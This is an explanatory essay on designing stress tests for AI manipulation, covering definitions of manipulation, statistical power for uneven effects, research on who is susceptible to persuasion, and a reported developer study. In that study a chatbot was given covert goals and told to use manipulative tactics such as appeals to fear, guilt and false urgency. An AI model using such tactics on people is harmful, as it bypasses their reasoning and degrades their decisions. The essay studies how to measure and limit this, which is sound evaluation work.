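# Using individual differences in susceptibility to design stress tests for AI influence

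## What a manipulation test measures and why the participants matter

A manipulation test is an experiment that estimates how far an AI system can change what people believe or do by bypassing their reasoning. Typically, researchers instruct a chatbot to push participants towards some view, let them talk with it, and then compare their answers with those of people who never talked with it. Some developers of large AI models now publish such results when they release a model, usually as an average over all participants. Researchers mostly recruit a general sample, often from an online panel, without checking how easily the participants are influenced. People disagree about whether such a sample is good enough. Testers could instead seek out people who differ in age, cognitive style or loneliness, or have language models play such people.

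### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Much of the vocabulary comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) built a test on that vocabulary.

El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that the person could in theory resist. This excludes coercion, because a threat to someone's safety leaves them no real choice, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. They separate rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation. They count an AI system's output as manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely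 to shape, reinforce or change what people do, believe or prefer; it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to subvert or degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. It bypasses reasoning when the person never becomes aware of the attempt, and weakens it when, for example, a chatbot stirs up a fear that the person notices but that overrides their better judgement. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Much manipulation involves no falsehood, as when a chatbot plays on someone's guilt while saying only true things. The definition depends on what an output is likely to do, so applying it doesn't require settling whether a language model intends anything.

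El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Who the participants are also matters, even before anyone measures an effect. On this account, arguments in a language or technical register that the listener cannot follow do not count as rational persuasion, however sound they are. The same paragraph about bond yields might therefore be rational persuasion for an accountant and manipulation for someone who is impressed by it without understanding it.

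### Harm from the process, harm from the outcome

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is the injury that the act itself does to a person's autonomy. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or action. On this account, manipulation always involves process harm, but it causes outcome harm only if it works and the change is bad for someone. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still cause outcome harm, as when a good argument convinces someone to feed a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to.

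Outcome harm depends heavily on the person. A chatbot that talks its users into counting calories may help one reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues use this case to argue that outcomes depend too much on context to be the only thing developers police. By contrast, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues read it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

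Researchers measure the two harms separately. Propensity is how often a system uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Akbulut and colleagues compute it as the share of a model's replies that contain at least one of eight cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. Efficacy is how much the system changes what people believe or do, compared with a control condition. In Akbulut and colleagues' study of 10,101 participants, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

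Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant who changes her mind over a good argument adds as much to the score as one who changes it out of fear. A high score is therefore only a proxy for possible harm.

The choice of participants affects the two measures differently. Propensity is a property of the text the model produces, so participants affect it only through what they type. Efficacy depends on both the system and the person, so the same model with the same instructions may score differently with different participants.

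### What a randomised comparison can show

Suppose a participant rates her support for a policy at 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, talks with a chatbot, and then rates it at 52. The chatbot may not have caused the increase, because her support might have risen after a few minutes' thought or after reading anything on the subject. The same problem arises in medicine. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials* (Harrer, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2023) reports that about a third of untreated cases of depression clear up within six months, so a patient's recovery does not show that the treatment worked.

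The quantity of interest is a difference between two outcomes for the same person at the same moment:

individual effect = (her rating if she talks with the chatbot) − (her rating if she does not)

Nobody can observe the chatbot's effect on one person, because she either talks with it or doesn't. Researchers can estimate the average of these individual effects with a randomised comparison, in which chance alone decides who talks with the chatbot and who goes into the control group. The two groups are then alike on average in every other respect, so the control group shows roughly what would have happened to the other group without the chatbot. The difference between the groups' mean outcomes is the estimate of the average effect.

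Susceptibility is how much a given attempt at influence changes a given person's beliefs or actions. Researchers cannot tell from a trial like this one which participants were susceptible, because someone who moved 40 points might have moved just as far without the chatbot. They can, however, estimate the average effect separately within groups that share a trait. A trait that makes the effect larger or smaller is called a moderator. For example, loneliness is a moderator if the chatbot moves lonely participants 6 points further than the control material does, but moves everyone else only 2 points further. Higher ratings from lonely participants in both arms would not by themselves make loneliness a moderator.

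### Two ways to get an average of 0.8 points

If a system moves 2% of its users by 40 points on a 100-point scale and has no effect on anyone else, its average effect is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points. The 2% is illustrative, though exploitable people also made up 2% of the simulated users in one training experiment.

Now test the system on a general sample of 1,000 people per arm. Ratings vary between people for all sorts of reasons, and a standard deviation of 25 points is a plausible figure for that variation. The standard error of the difference between the arms, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into the estimate, is then

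√(25²/1,000 + 25²/1,000) ≈ 1.1 points.

Because the effect is smaller than the noise, a trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in nine. The other eight times, the researchers would report finding no effect, and many readers would take this to mean that there was none, which Harrer and colleagues list among the common errors in interpreting trials. The trial would need some 15,300 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 points. Yet if the system has 100 million users, two million of them would have moved 40 points, enough to take someone from 30 to 70.

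Testing more participants would reduce the noise, but this system would still have the same average effect as one that moves every user by 0.8 points.

| | 2% of users move 40 points | Every user moves 0.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Standard deviation after the conversation | about 25.6 | 25 |
| Users who move, out of 100 million | 2 million | 100 million |
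| Users who cross the midpoint (rough figure, for ratings evenly spread over the scale) | 800,000 | 800,000 |

The bottom row shows that the same number of people change sides in both cases, so that count alone doesn't make the concentrated case worse. But the people who change sides are different. When everyone moves a little, those who cross started between 49.2 and 50. They were nearly undecided, and they probably lose little by their own standards. When a few people move a lot, those who cross include some who started at 15 and were firmly opposed. The same two million people are presumably also at risk in the next conversation and on the next topic.

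In principle, the spread of the ratings distinguishes the two cases, because a few people who move a lot widen it. Here they widen it by about 0.6 points, which is less than the sampling error on that comparison, around 0.8 points with 1,000 people per arm if the ratings follow a bell curve. Nestler and Salditt (2024), in *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests*, simulated several statistical tests for whether an effect varies between people and found that all had low power (little chance of detecting real variation) in small and moderate samples.

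We need data to tell which case better describes AI influence, and medicine has precedents for both. *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials* puts the average effect of antidepressants at about two points on a standard depression scale, while researchers assume a patient would need three to seven points to benefit noticeably. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, a review of published trials, found that in most of them the variability of patients' responses barely changed or even fell under treatment, as one would expect if the treatment moved everyone by a similar amount. This counts against the common assumption in psychiatry that some patients gain far more than the average. It is also a reason not to assume that every null result hides a strongly affected 2%, though it is weaker evidence against a very small group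 of large movers, because they would barely alter the spread.

Effects can also cancel out across people, so an average near zero can coexist with real losses for some. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a study of adolescents in which the association between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest. The study illustrates how this can happen but does not establish cause and effect.

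If a questionnaire let researchers raise the share of susceptible people in the sample from 2% to 10%, the average effect would be 4 points, more than three times its standard error, with the same 1,000 people per arm. Looking for susceptible groups after the results are in is much riskier, because anyone who splits a sample often enough will find some group with a striking result. *Understanding heterogeneity of treatment effect in critical care trials* (Tirupakuzhi Vijayaraghavan, Besen and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard cautionary example, an analysis of a large heart-attack trial that broke down the effect of aspirin by patients' zodiac signs. It recommends specifying subgroups in advance and having a reason for choosing them. Li and colleagues note that in AI evaluation, an average can conceal a harmed subgroup, and a badly designed subgroup analysis can produce one that does not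 exist.

### Susceptibility, exposure and severity

People often use "vulnerable" for three separate properties. A person may be easy to influence, which is susceptibility. A person may be likely to encounter manipulation, for example because they spend hours a day with a companion chatbot or because fraudsters have their phone number. Or a person may stand to lose a lot if an attempt succeeds. A retired man may be harder to fool than his grandson and still have more to lose, because he cannot earn back a pension lost to a scam.

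As a rough sketch, the harm that a person can expect is a product:

expected harm ≈ (chance of meeting an attempt) × (change if it happens) × (damage per unit of change)

A randomised trial provides evidence about only the middle term. The researchers set the chance of an attempt themselves by assigning people to the chatbot, and they cannot cause the harm in order to measure it, since Akbulut and colleagues state that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible. The terms may well be positively correlated. If lonely people are both easier to influence and heavier users of chatbots, then multiplying the population averages of the three terms will understate the total harm. Some terms may also be negatively correlated. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that political beliefs are particularly hard to shift by manipulation and that shifting them does more harm.

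People regularly mistake evidence about one property for evidence about another. El-Sayed and colleagues include youth, some mental health conditions, loneliness, lack of knowledge of the subject, and poverty in their appendix on what predisposes an audience to persuasion. For loneliness, they cite a study in which lonely people shared slightly more information with companion agents. A manipulator may well be able to use that information, so the finding bears on risk, but it does not show that lonely people change their beliefs more than other people do under the same attempt. Likewise, if a survey shows that a group loses more money to fraud, the cause could be more attempts, weaker resistance or larger savings.

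### Whom to test

A developer who wants to measure efficacy has three options. One is to use a general sample, which is relatively easy to recruit. It estimates an average effect for people like those on the panel, but it has the weaknesses shown in the 2% example.

Researchers can also select a sample that varies in traits they suspect moderate the effect of manipulation. They might recruit enough people over 70, enough with high scores on a loneliness questionnaire, and enough at both ends of the scale for need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy and seek effortful thinking. Testing on such a sample can serve as a stress test, which is a test run under the conditions, or on the people, where harm is most likely. The sample includes more people from suspected high-risk groups, but its raw average no longer describes ordinary users, and the test exposes people to manipulation who might be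 hurt most by it. Akbulut and colleagues recruited through crowd-working platforms and left techniques aimed at vulnerable populations to future work.

The remaining option is to replace the participants with simulated users. A simulated user is a language model that plays a person in conversation with the system under test, following a persona, which is a written description of the traits and circumstances it should act out. Researchers can write personas for a thousand lonely people in an afternoon, and no one is harmed. Simulated users may work well for measuring propensity, since researchers measure it from the tested system's own text. Their usefulness for measuring efficacy depends on validity, the degree to which a test measures what researchers take it to measure. If a simulated widower agrees to move his savings, this shows only that one model wrote words of agreement in reply to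 another.

The value of adding the selected sample or the simulated users to the general sample depends first on whether researchers can predict who will be influenced from traits they can measure beforehand, such as age, need for cognition or loneliness.

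## Persuasion experiments before chatbots

Psychologists have studied who is easy to persuade since at least the early 1950s, when Carl Hovland's group at Yale ran experiments on how speeches, articles and films change opinions. Most later research measured persuasion of any kind, so its findings about susceptibility apply to manipulation only by extension.

### Taking a message in and yielding to it

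In 1968 the social psychologist William McGuire split attitude change into two steps. A person has to take the message in, by paying attention to it and understanding it, and then has to yield to it, by accepting its conclusion. Much later research, as Chaiken (1980) pointed out, assumed that anything about the speaker, the message or the audience works through one of these steps. In probabilities:

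chance of attitude change = (chance of taking the message in) × (chance of yielding to it after taking it in)

Some traits make people more likely to take in a message but less likely to yield to it. Someone who follows complicated arguments easily will take in more of a leaflet but also notice more of its flaws. In the made-up examples below, the chance of yielding falls from 80% to 20% as the trait rises, and only the difficulty of the message differs between examples.

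| | Low on the trait | Middle | High on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of yielding after taking it in | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Leaflet: chance of taking it in | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| **Leaflet: chance of attitude change** | **16%** | **25%** | **16%** |
| Slogan: chance of taking it in | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| **Slogan: chance of attitude change** | **72%** | **48%** | **20%** |
| Technical report: chance of taking it in | 5% | 20% | 80% |
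| **Technical report: chance of attitude change** | **4%** | **10%** | **16%** |

The leaflet persuades people in the middle of the range most, because those at the low end mostly miss the message and those at the high end mostly reject it. If the chance of taking in a message rises in a straight line with the trait t, as a + bt, and the chance of yielding falls as c − dt, then their product, the chance of being persuaded, peaks at t = ½(c/d − a/b). With t running from 0 to 1, the leaflet's peak is at 0.5. The slogan's peak is at about −3.8, far below the lowest possible score, so persuadability falls as the trait rises.

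If researchers sorted people into only two groups, high and low on the trait, they would find 16% in both for the leaflet and conclude that the trait doesn't matter. They would need at least three levels of the trait to see a peak in the middle.

In 1992, Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested the model in *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies). They found the hump for self-esteem, with people of moderate self-esteem changing their opinions more than people with low or high self-esteem. They attributed this to poor reception at the low end and reluctance to yield at the high end. Intelligence showed no hump, as people of lower intelligence were more open to influence than people of higher intelligence.

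McGuire's model can accommodate both results. If the messages in the intelligence studies were easy enough for nearly everyone to follow, the slogan rows apply. But if researchers are free to assume how hard a message is to follow, the model can fit a rising line, a falling line or a hump. This flexibility is a weakness, because the model predicts little about a new kind of message until someone measures how much of it people take in.

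A chatbot probably makes reception easier for everyone because, unlike a leaflet, it can rephrase a point, answer questions about it and use simpler language. If so, differences in yielding should matter more than they did in the older experiments, and people who were partly protected from persuasion by poor reception would lose some of that protection. This prediction follows from the model, but the older experiments could not test it.

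### Need for cognition

McGuire's two steps don't explain how people decide whether to yield. Chaiken distinguished processing a message's content in detail from relying on simple rules, such as trusting people one likes. In one of her experiments, participants read a message with either two or six arguments from a likeable or unlikeable communicator. Participants who expected to discuss the topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, whether or not the communicator was likeable. Those who expected to discuss a different topic were persuaded more by the likeable communicator, regardless of the number of arguments.

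Richard Petty and John Cacioppo made a similar distinction in their elaboration likelihood model, set out in full in *Communication and Persuasion* (1986). "Elaboration" is their term for thinking about the arguments in a message. When people are motivated and able to think, they follow the central route, and the quality of the arguments determines how much their opinions change. Otherwise they follow the peripheral route, where cues such as an expert title or a pleasant manner have more influence. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most cases fall between them. According to the model, opinions people form by thinking also last longer and better resist later attack.

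Need for cognition is a lasting difference between people in how motivated they are to think. Cacioppo and Petty published a questionnaire to measure it in 1982, and an 18-item version with a colleague in 1984. A high score does not mean someone is good at effortful thinking. In experiments that Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris reported in 1983, students high in need for cognition distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments than students low in it.

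Whether thoughtful people are harder to persuade depends on the strength of the message, though people often conclude that they resist persuasion in general. Suppose that people high in need for cognition move 10 points for a strong message and 2 points for a weak one, while people low in it move 7 and 5. Both groups move 6 points on average, so a trial that mixed strong and weak messages without recording which was which would find no difference between them. A trial with only strong messages would find the thoughtful group more susceptible.

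This makes it hard to predict how need for cognition will moderate the effects of manipulation. People low in need for cognition should be more at risk when a chatbot relies on flattery or false urgency and its arguments are poor. But enjoying an argument may not protect people when it is detailed and well organised but built on invented evidence, because checking a false statistic takes outside knowledge. Under the elaboration likelihood model, thoughtful people who fall for such an argument would also hold the false belief for longer.

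A person's place on the continuum also depends on the topic. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, pooled experiments on people who had a personal stake in the topic. When a message touched on their lasting values, more involved people were harder to persuade. When it concerned outcomes they wanted for themselves, strong arguments persuaded more involved people more and weak arguments persuaded them less, though the effect for weak arguments was less consistent. A single susceptibility score would therefore miss that the same woman may be hard to persuade about abortion but easy to persuade about her pension.

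### Personality and age

Guesses about which personalities are easy to persuade have often been wrong. Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023), in *A Persuadable Type?*, asked 1,199 Americans for their opinions, on a scale from 0 to 10, about free trade and about slowing the economy to counter climate change. After each answer, respondents read a counterargument to it, presented as coming from an unbiased expert report, and gave their opinion again. About 43% moved towards the counterargument, just under half did not move, and 8% to 9% moved away from it.

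The researchers had predicted the effect of each trait in advance. Conscientious respondents resisted persuasion, as predicted. Agreeable respondents also resisted, although the researchers had expected them to give way. Also contrary to the predictions, introverts resisted more than extraverts, and people who scored high on narcissism or psychopathy were somewhat easier to persuade. Conscientious and introverted respondents rated the counterarguments as more reasonable than others did, yet changed their views less. Respondents could thus find an argument reasonable without yielding to it, much as McGuire's model allows.

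This study had no control group that answered twice without reading anything in between. People who answer carelessly may change their ratings for no reason, and their carelessness could also distort their personality scores. Some of the apparent persuadability may therefore reflect careless answering, though this would not easily explain why so many more people moved towards the counterargument than away from it.

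Studies of age have faced the same problem. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin, in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), used American election surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly, in 1956–1960, 1972–1976 and 1980. They fitted statistical models that separate real changes of opinion from unreliable answers, and compared age groups. Under one hypothesis, people become gradually more resistant to change throughout life. Under the "impressionable years" hypothesis, people are highly susceptible in late adolescence and early adulthood, after which susceptibility drops steeply and stays low. The data supported the impressionable years hypothesis.

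Krosnick later changed his view of old age when he and Penny Visser found, in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* (1998), that susceptibility was high in early adulthood, low in middle age and higher again late in life. Later studies with large representative samples found the same U shape. Visser and Krosnick also found that middle-aged people attached more importance to their attitudes, felt more certain of them and believed they knew more about the subject than younger or older people did. Perhaps low certainty, rather than age itself, makes people easier to persuade. A tester could measure certainty with one question about how sure participants are of their opinion on the topic.

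The two accounts agree about young adults but differ on old people, and the later account has more data behind it. Both rely heavily on how much opinions change in ordinary life, which depends on exposure as well as susceptibility. Young adults leave home, start jobs and meet new people, so they may change their minds more often because more things happen to them. *Opening "Openness to Change"*, a study in *Political Research Quarterly*, addressed this problem by studying the Watergate scandal, which young and old people experienced at the same time. Young adults were still more sensitive to it. Similar doubts apply to the rise in susceptibility in old age, because retirement and bereavement also change whom people listen to.

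A U shape is easy to miss. If people in their twenties and seventies each moved 6 points and people in their forties moved 2, a straight line fitted to the data could be flat. Many samples also contain too few old people to show the right-hand side of the U. In Nai and colleagues' study, the average age was 39.6 years with a standard deviation of 12.6, so few respondents can have been over 70.

### A questionnaire for persuadability

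The Susceptibility to Persuasion II scale combines several traits into a single score, instead of testing them one by one. Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, built it mainly to study why people go along with scams. They gave nearly 140 items from existing questionnaires to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After dropping items that did not fit together, they kept 54, in ten subscales: premeditation, need for consistency, sensation seeking, self-control, social influence, need for similarity, risk preferences, attitudes towards advertising, need for cognition and need for uniqueness. A brief version has 30 items.

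The scale's items are highly consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and normally runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.95 for the full scale among the 779 usable respondents. Tang, Lam and Garrett (2024), in *Validation of the brief version of the Susceptibility to Persuasion-II scale*, later found the same ten-part structure in a Canadian sample. A consistent questionnaire can still measure the wrong thing, and Modic and colleagues' second study provides evidence on whether this one does.

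The final sample had 6,609 respondents recruited through the BBC Future website, of whom 71% were men and 76% had at least a university degree. They read descriptions of ten common scams, including fake lotteries, cheap rentals and requests for bank logins. For each scam they had come across in the past three years, they rated how believable it had seemed at first, from 1 to 7. They also reported whether they had responded to any (42% had) and whether they had lost anything (22% had).

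The overall score correlated at about 0.25 with how believable people had found the scams, and in a regression it accounted for 5% of the variation in believability. The subscales differed in what they added at each stage:

| Outcome | Subscales that predicted it (p < 0.05) | Fit of the whole model (Nagelkerke R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one scam plausible | 8 of 10 | 0.10 |
| Responded to a scam | 5 of 10 | 0.07 |
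| Lost something | 1 of 10 | 0.31 |

Nagelkerke R² is roughly the share of variation explained, adapted for yes-or-no outcomes. The 0.31 for losses does not measure the predictive power of the subscales alone, because that model also includes whether the person had responded to a scam, which multiplied the odds of a loss nearly twelvefold. Of the ten subscales, only need for uniqueness predicted losses at the usual significance threshold, and each extra point on it raised the odds by 7%. Social influence did best at the plausibility stage, where each point raised the odds by 37%, while a point on the need-for-cognition subscale changed the odds by 15%.

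On their research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, the scale's developers called premeditation the strongest factor. It is strongest in that it accounts for the largest share of the variation in people's answers to the questionnaire. Premeditation did not predict any of the three outcomes for scams overall, but a lack of it did predict responding to romance scams and losing something to them.

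Respondents in this validation study reported both their traits and their scam history from memory in one sitting, and the study did not observe anyone being persuaded. A man who lost money to a scam last year may describe himself as impulsive because of that loss. Reported responses and losses also depend on which scams reached each person. The scale therefore has modest support as a predictor of what people say about their past encounters with scams, but this study gives no direct evidence that it predicts how much a conversation will persuade someone.

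Even a correlation of 0.25 would be of some use, though. In the earlier example, a system moves 2% of people by 40 points. If susceptibility and questionnaire scores both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.25, about 5% of people in the top tenth of scores would be susceptible. The average effect in that tenth would be about 2 points, compared with 0.8 among people in general. A trial with 1,000 people per arm would have about a 40% chance of detecting the effect if it recruited only from the top tenth, compared with about 11% if it recruited from everyone. An 80% chance would require about 2,700 people per arm instead of 15,300, but researchers would have to give the questionnaire to about 55,000 people to find enough high scorers.

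That saves money if a questionnaire costs much less than a conversation, but 95% of the people it selected would not belong to the vulnerable group researchers were looking for. The correlation of 0.25 is probably an overestimate, because both measures are self-reports.

Scam research and persuasion research don't always identify the same people as susceptible either. Modic and colleagues describe earlier findings that agreeableness and introversion play a part in going along with scams, but agreeable and introverted people in Nai and colleagues' study were harder to persuade. Modic and colleagues also cite work describing scam compliance as a lapse of judgement with no direct link to intelligence, which seems to conflict with Rhodes and Wood's result. Either some of these findings are wrong or susceptibility depends on what the influencer is trying to achieve.

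### Evidence that people respond alike

Some political scientists doubt that susceptibility to persuasion varies much. In the largest test of the idea, *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 randomised experiments on 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, a nationally representative sample watched current campaign advertisements or, in the control group, a car insurance advertisement. Participants then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they would vote.

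On average, an advertisement moved ratings by 0.049 points in the intended direction, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for people in closely fought states and elsewhere, and for attack and promotional advertisements. Democrats responded more to advertisements favouring their own side (0.106 points, against −0.026 for those favouring Republicans), but Republicans showed no such pattern.

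Coppock and colleagues also explain how a literature could report many moderators even if none were real. If journals had published only their statistically significant results on candidate ratings, readers would have seen four of the 59 experiments: a large negative effect in May, a large positive one in October and two more negative ones that month. Theorists would have tried to explain what was special about those advertisements or those weeks. Taken together, the 59 results look much like one small effect plus sampling error. The warning applies to any single study that links a trait to persuadability, including Nai and colleagues' study of personality. Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) extends the argument beyond advertising. In its survey experiments, different groups of Americans responded to political information by changing their minds in the same direction and by roughly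 similar amounts.

This is strong evidence about party and place, but much weaker evidence about individual people. Coppock and colleagues did not measure need for cognition or personality, because they spent their budget on many short surveys, and they used age only as a control variable. They acknowledge that other moderators might exist, but they also conclude that effects do not vary greatly "from person to person", which a comparison of group averages cannot establish. People can only move by whole points on a five-point scale, so an average shift of 0.049 points means that, on balance, about one person in twenty ticked the next box. As in the earlier 0.8-point example, the average cannot show whether everyone was influenced slightly or only a few people responded.

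"Small" here also means small on the rating scale. When Coppock and colleagues split the audience by party and by type of state, the true effects on candidate ratings had an estimated standard deviation of 0.15 points around an average of 0.056. Sampling error alone would be very unlikely to produce that much variation. Most effects would then lie between roughly −0.24 and 0.36 points. The variation comes from the advertisements as well as the audience, and the same test detected none in the effects on voting intentions. Coppock and colleagues are right that none of these effects would transform a campaign. But the standard deviation is nearly three times the average, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this study that everyone responds alike where the average effect is much larger.

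### From advertisements to conversations and private decisions

These results are relevant to AI manipulation, not just to honest persuasion, because the advertisements included 30 that attacked Donald Trump and 11 that attacked Hillary Clinton, and attack advertising often works by stirring up fear or contempt. If manipulative tactics reliably exposed large differences between voters of different parties, the results should have shown some trace of that.

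Prior knowledge is a better reason for caution. By 2016 nearly every American adult had an opinion of Clinton and Trump, and each experiment added one advertisement to a campaign that had aired hundreds of thousands. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) quote an earlier review by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman that put the persuasive effect of political messages in general elections close to zero. Voters are easier to persuade when they know less. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* describes research by Vavreck and two co-authors on television advertising from 2000 to 2018. The effects they found were significantly larger in lower-profile contests, such as House elections, though still small. People often ask chatbots about things they know little about, so those contests may be the closer comparison.

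Conversations also last longer than advertisements, and length could turn a small difference between people into a large one. Suppose each message closes 1% of the remaining gap between one person's opinion and the chatbot's position, and 2% of the gap for a second person. No realistic experiment could detect the difference after one message, but after 50 messages the first person would have moved 39% of the way and the second 64%. The difference would shrink again in a very long conversation, as both people approached full agreement.

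It is uncertain whether influence builds up like this. Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one extra advertisement and say that their data cannot show the effect of a whole campaign. They found that advertisements worked about as well in closely fought states, where people had already seen many more of them, as elsewhere, so repetition had not obviously weakened the effect. However, Kalla and Broockman found that early persuasion in general elections had decayed by election day. A chatbot that someone talks to every evening might renew its influence faster than it decays, but an experiment with a single advertisement cannot show whether it does.

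The presence of other people also matters. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a participant judged which of three lines matched a fourth after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group on about a third of these trials, but about a quarter of them never did, while some did so nearly every time. People working alone almost never made a mistake, so nearly every error can be attributed to the group, making this a rare case where individual susceptibility is visible. When one actor gave a different answer from the rest, conformity dropped sharply. An election campaign constantly exposes people to dissent, through the other side's advertisements and their own relatives, but someone alone with a companion chatbot may hear none.

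People also often make private decisions without hearing an opposing view, and the evidence on these decisions looks least like a small effect spread evenly across people. Modic and colleagues' respondents gave the lottery email an average believability of 1.18 on a scale where 1 meant "not at all believable", so the great majority must have dismissed it. Fraudsters keep sending such emails because a few people answer, but an experiment that averaged over all recipients would find an effect close to zero.

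## How developers test for manipulation on people now

Developers' own tests of manipulation also average results over all participants. Akbulut and colleagues describe one such test in unusual detail. It consisted of nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, personal finance and health) and three countries. There were 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

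### Cards, chatbots and odds ratios

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between a stronger food supplement and one with fewer side effects.

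The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups of about equal size. The control group read information cards that favoured one side. The other two groups had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a covert goal, such as persuading the participant to favour the risky fund. In one of these groups, the researchers instructed the model not to invent information or deceive anyone, and in the other they instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics. Because the cards were also one-sided, the experiments measure the chatbot's effect relative to slanted reading material, which is probably smaller than its effect relative to no material.

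The researchers measured changes in belief in two ways. If a participant started on the opposite side from the chatbot or the cards, they recorded whether she crossed the midpoint of the scale. If she started on the same side, or at exactly 50, they recorded whether she moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end, for example from 60 to 80.

They also gave participants two chances to act. One cost nothing: signing a petition, or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser. The other involved money. Participants could donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra $1 on their investment plan, or trade some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. (The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.)

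Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 316 people strengthened their view after talking with the chatbot that had manipulative instructions and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. Among those who read the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. Dividing 0.96 by 0.20 gives an odds ratio of about 4.8, where 1 would mean no difference. The share of people who strengthened their view was about 2.9 times as large with the chatbot (49%) as with the cards (17%), not 4.8 times.

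### Results by topic

The percentages below follow from the published counts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and manipulative tactics | Odds ratio, tactics against cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46%* | 49%* | 2.10 |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55%* | 56%* | 1.46 |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* | 1.34 |
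| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62%* | 65%* | 3.44 |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42%* | 49%* | 4.76 |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* | 1.52 |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55%* | 1.42 |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50%* | 59% | 1.04 |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 |
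| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 |

The chatbot had its largest effects in finance, and it generally changed beliefs more than actions. The only significant effect on a decision about money was on staking the bonus. This effect is hard to interpret because participants staked the bonus on whatever plan they had settled on. Someone who rejected the chatbot's advice and staked the bonus on her own plan would also count, so the measure partly reflects confidence.

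On health topics, the chatbot without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it duller to talk to. Participants rated this chatbot's helpfulness at 2.7 out of 5, compared with 4.3 in the matching policy group.

King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, which summarises the study for Google DeepMind, that the AI was least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. With manipulative instructions, the chatbot won over 55% of its opponents on health and only 49% on policy. The ranking of topics therefore depends partly on how persuasive the cards were, and a developer could get a reassuring odds ratio by writing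 more persuasive cards.

The belief measures also discard the size of each person's change, which would help in studying susceptibility. A move from 49 to 51 counts as changing sides, but a much larger move from 5 to 45 does not. A move from 96 to 98 counts as strengthening. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published shares whether many people shifted slightly or a few shifted a lot. The full distribution of changes in each group would help.

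### More manipulation, similar results

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check each of Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for the eight manipulative tactics. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering", or setting the participant against a group of outsiders.

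These rates are approximate. The checking model's judgments matched those of experts on about 95% of clear examples, but matched those of human raters on only 57% of harder cases. When the model flagged a tactic in the harder cases, the raters disagreed about 30% of the time.

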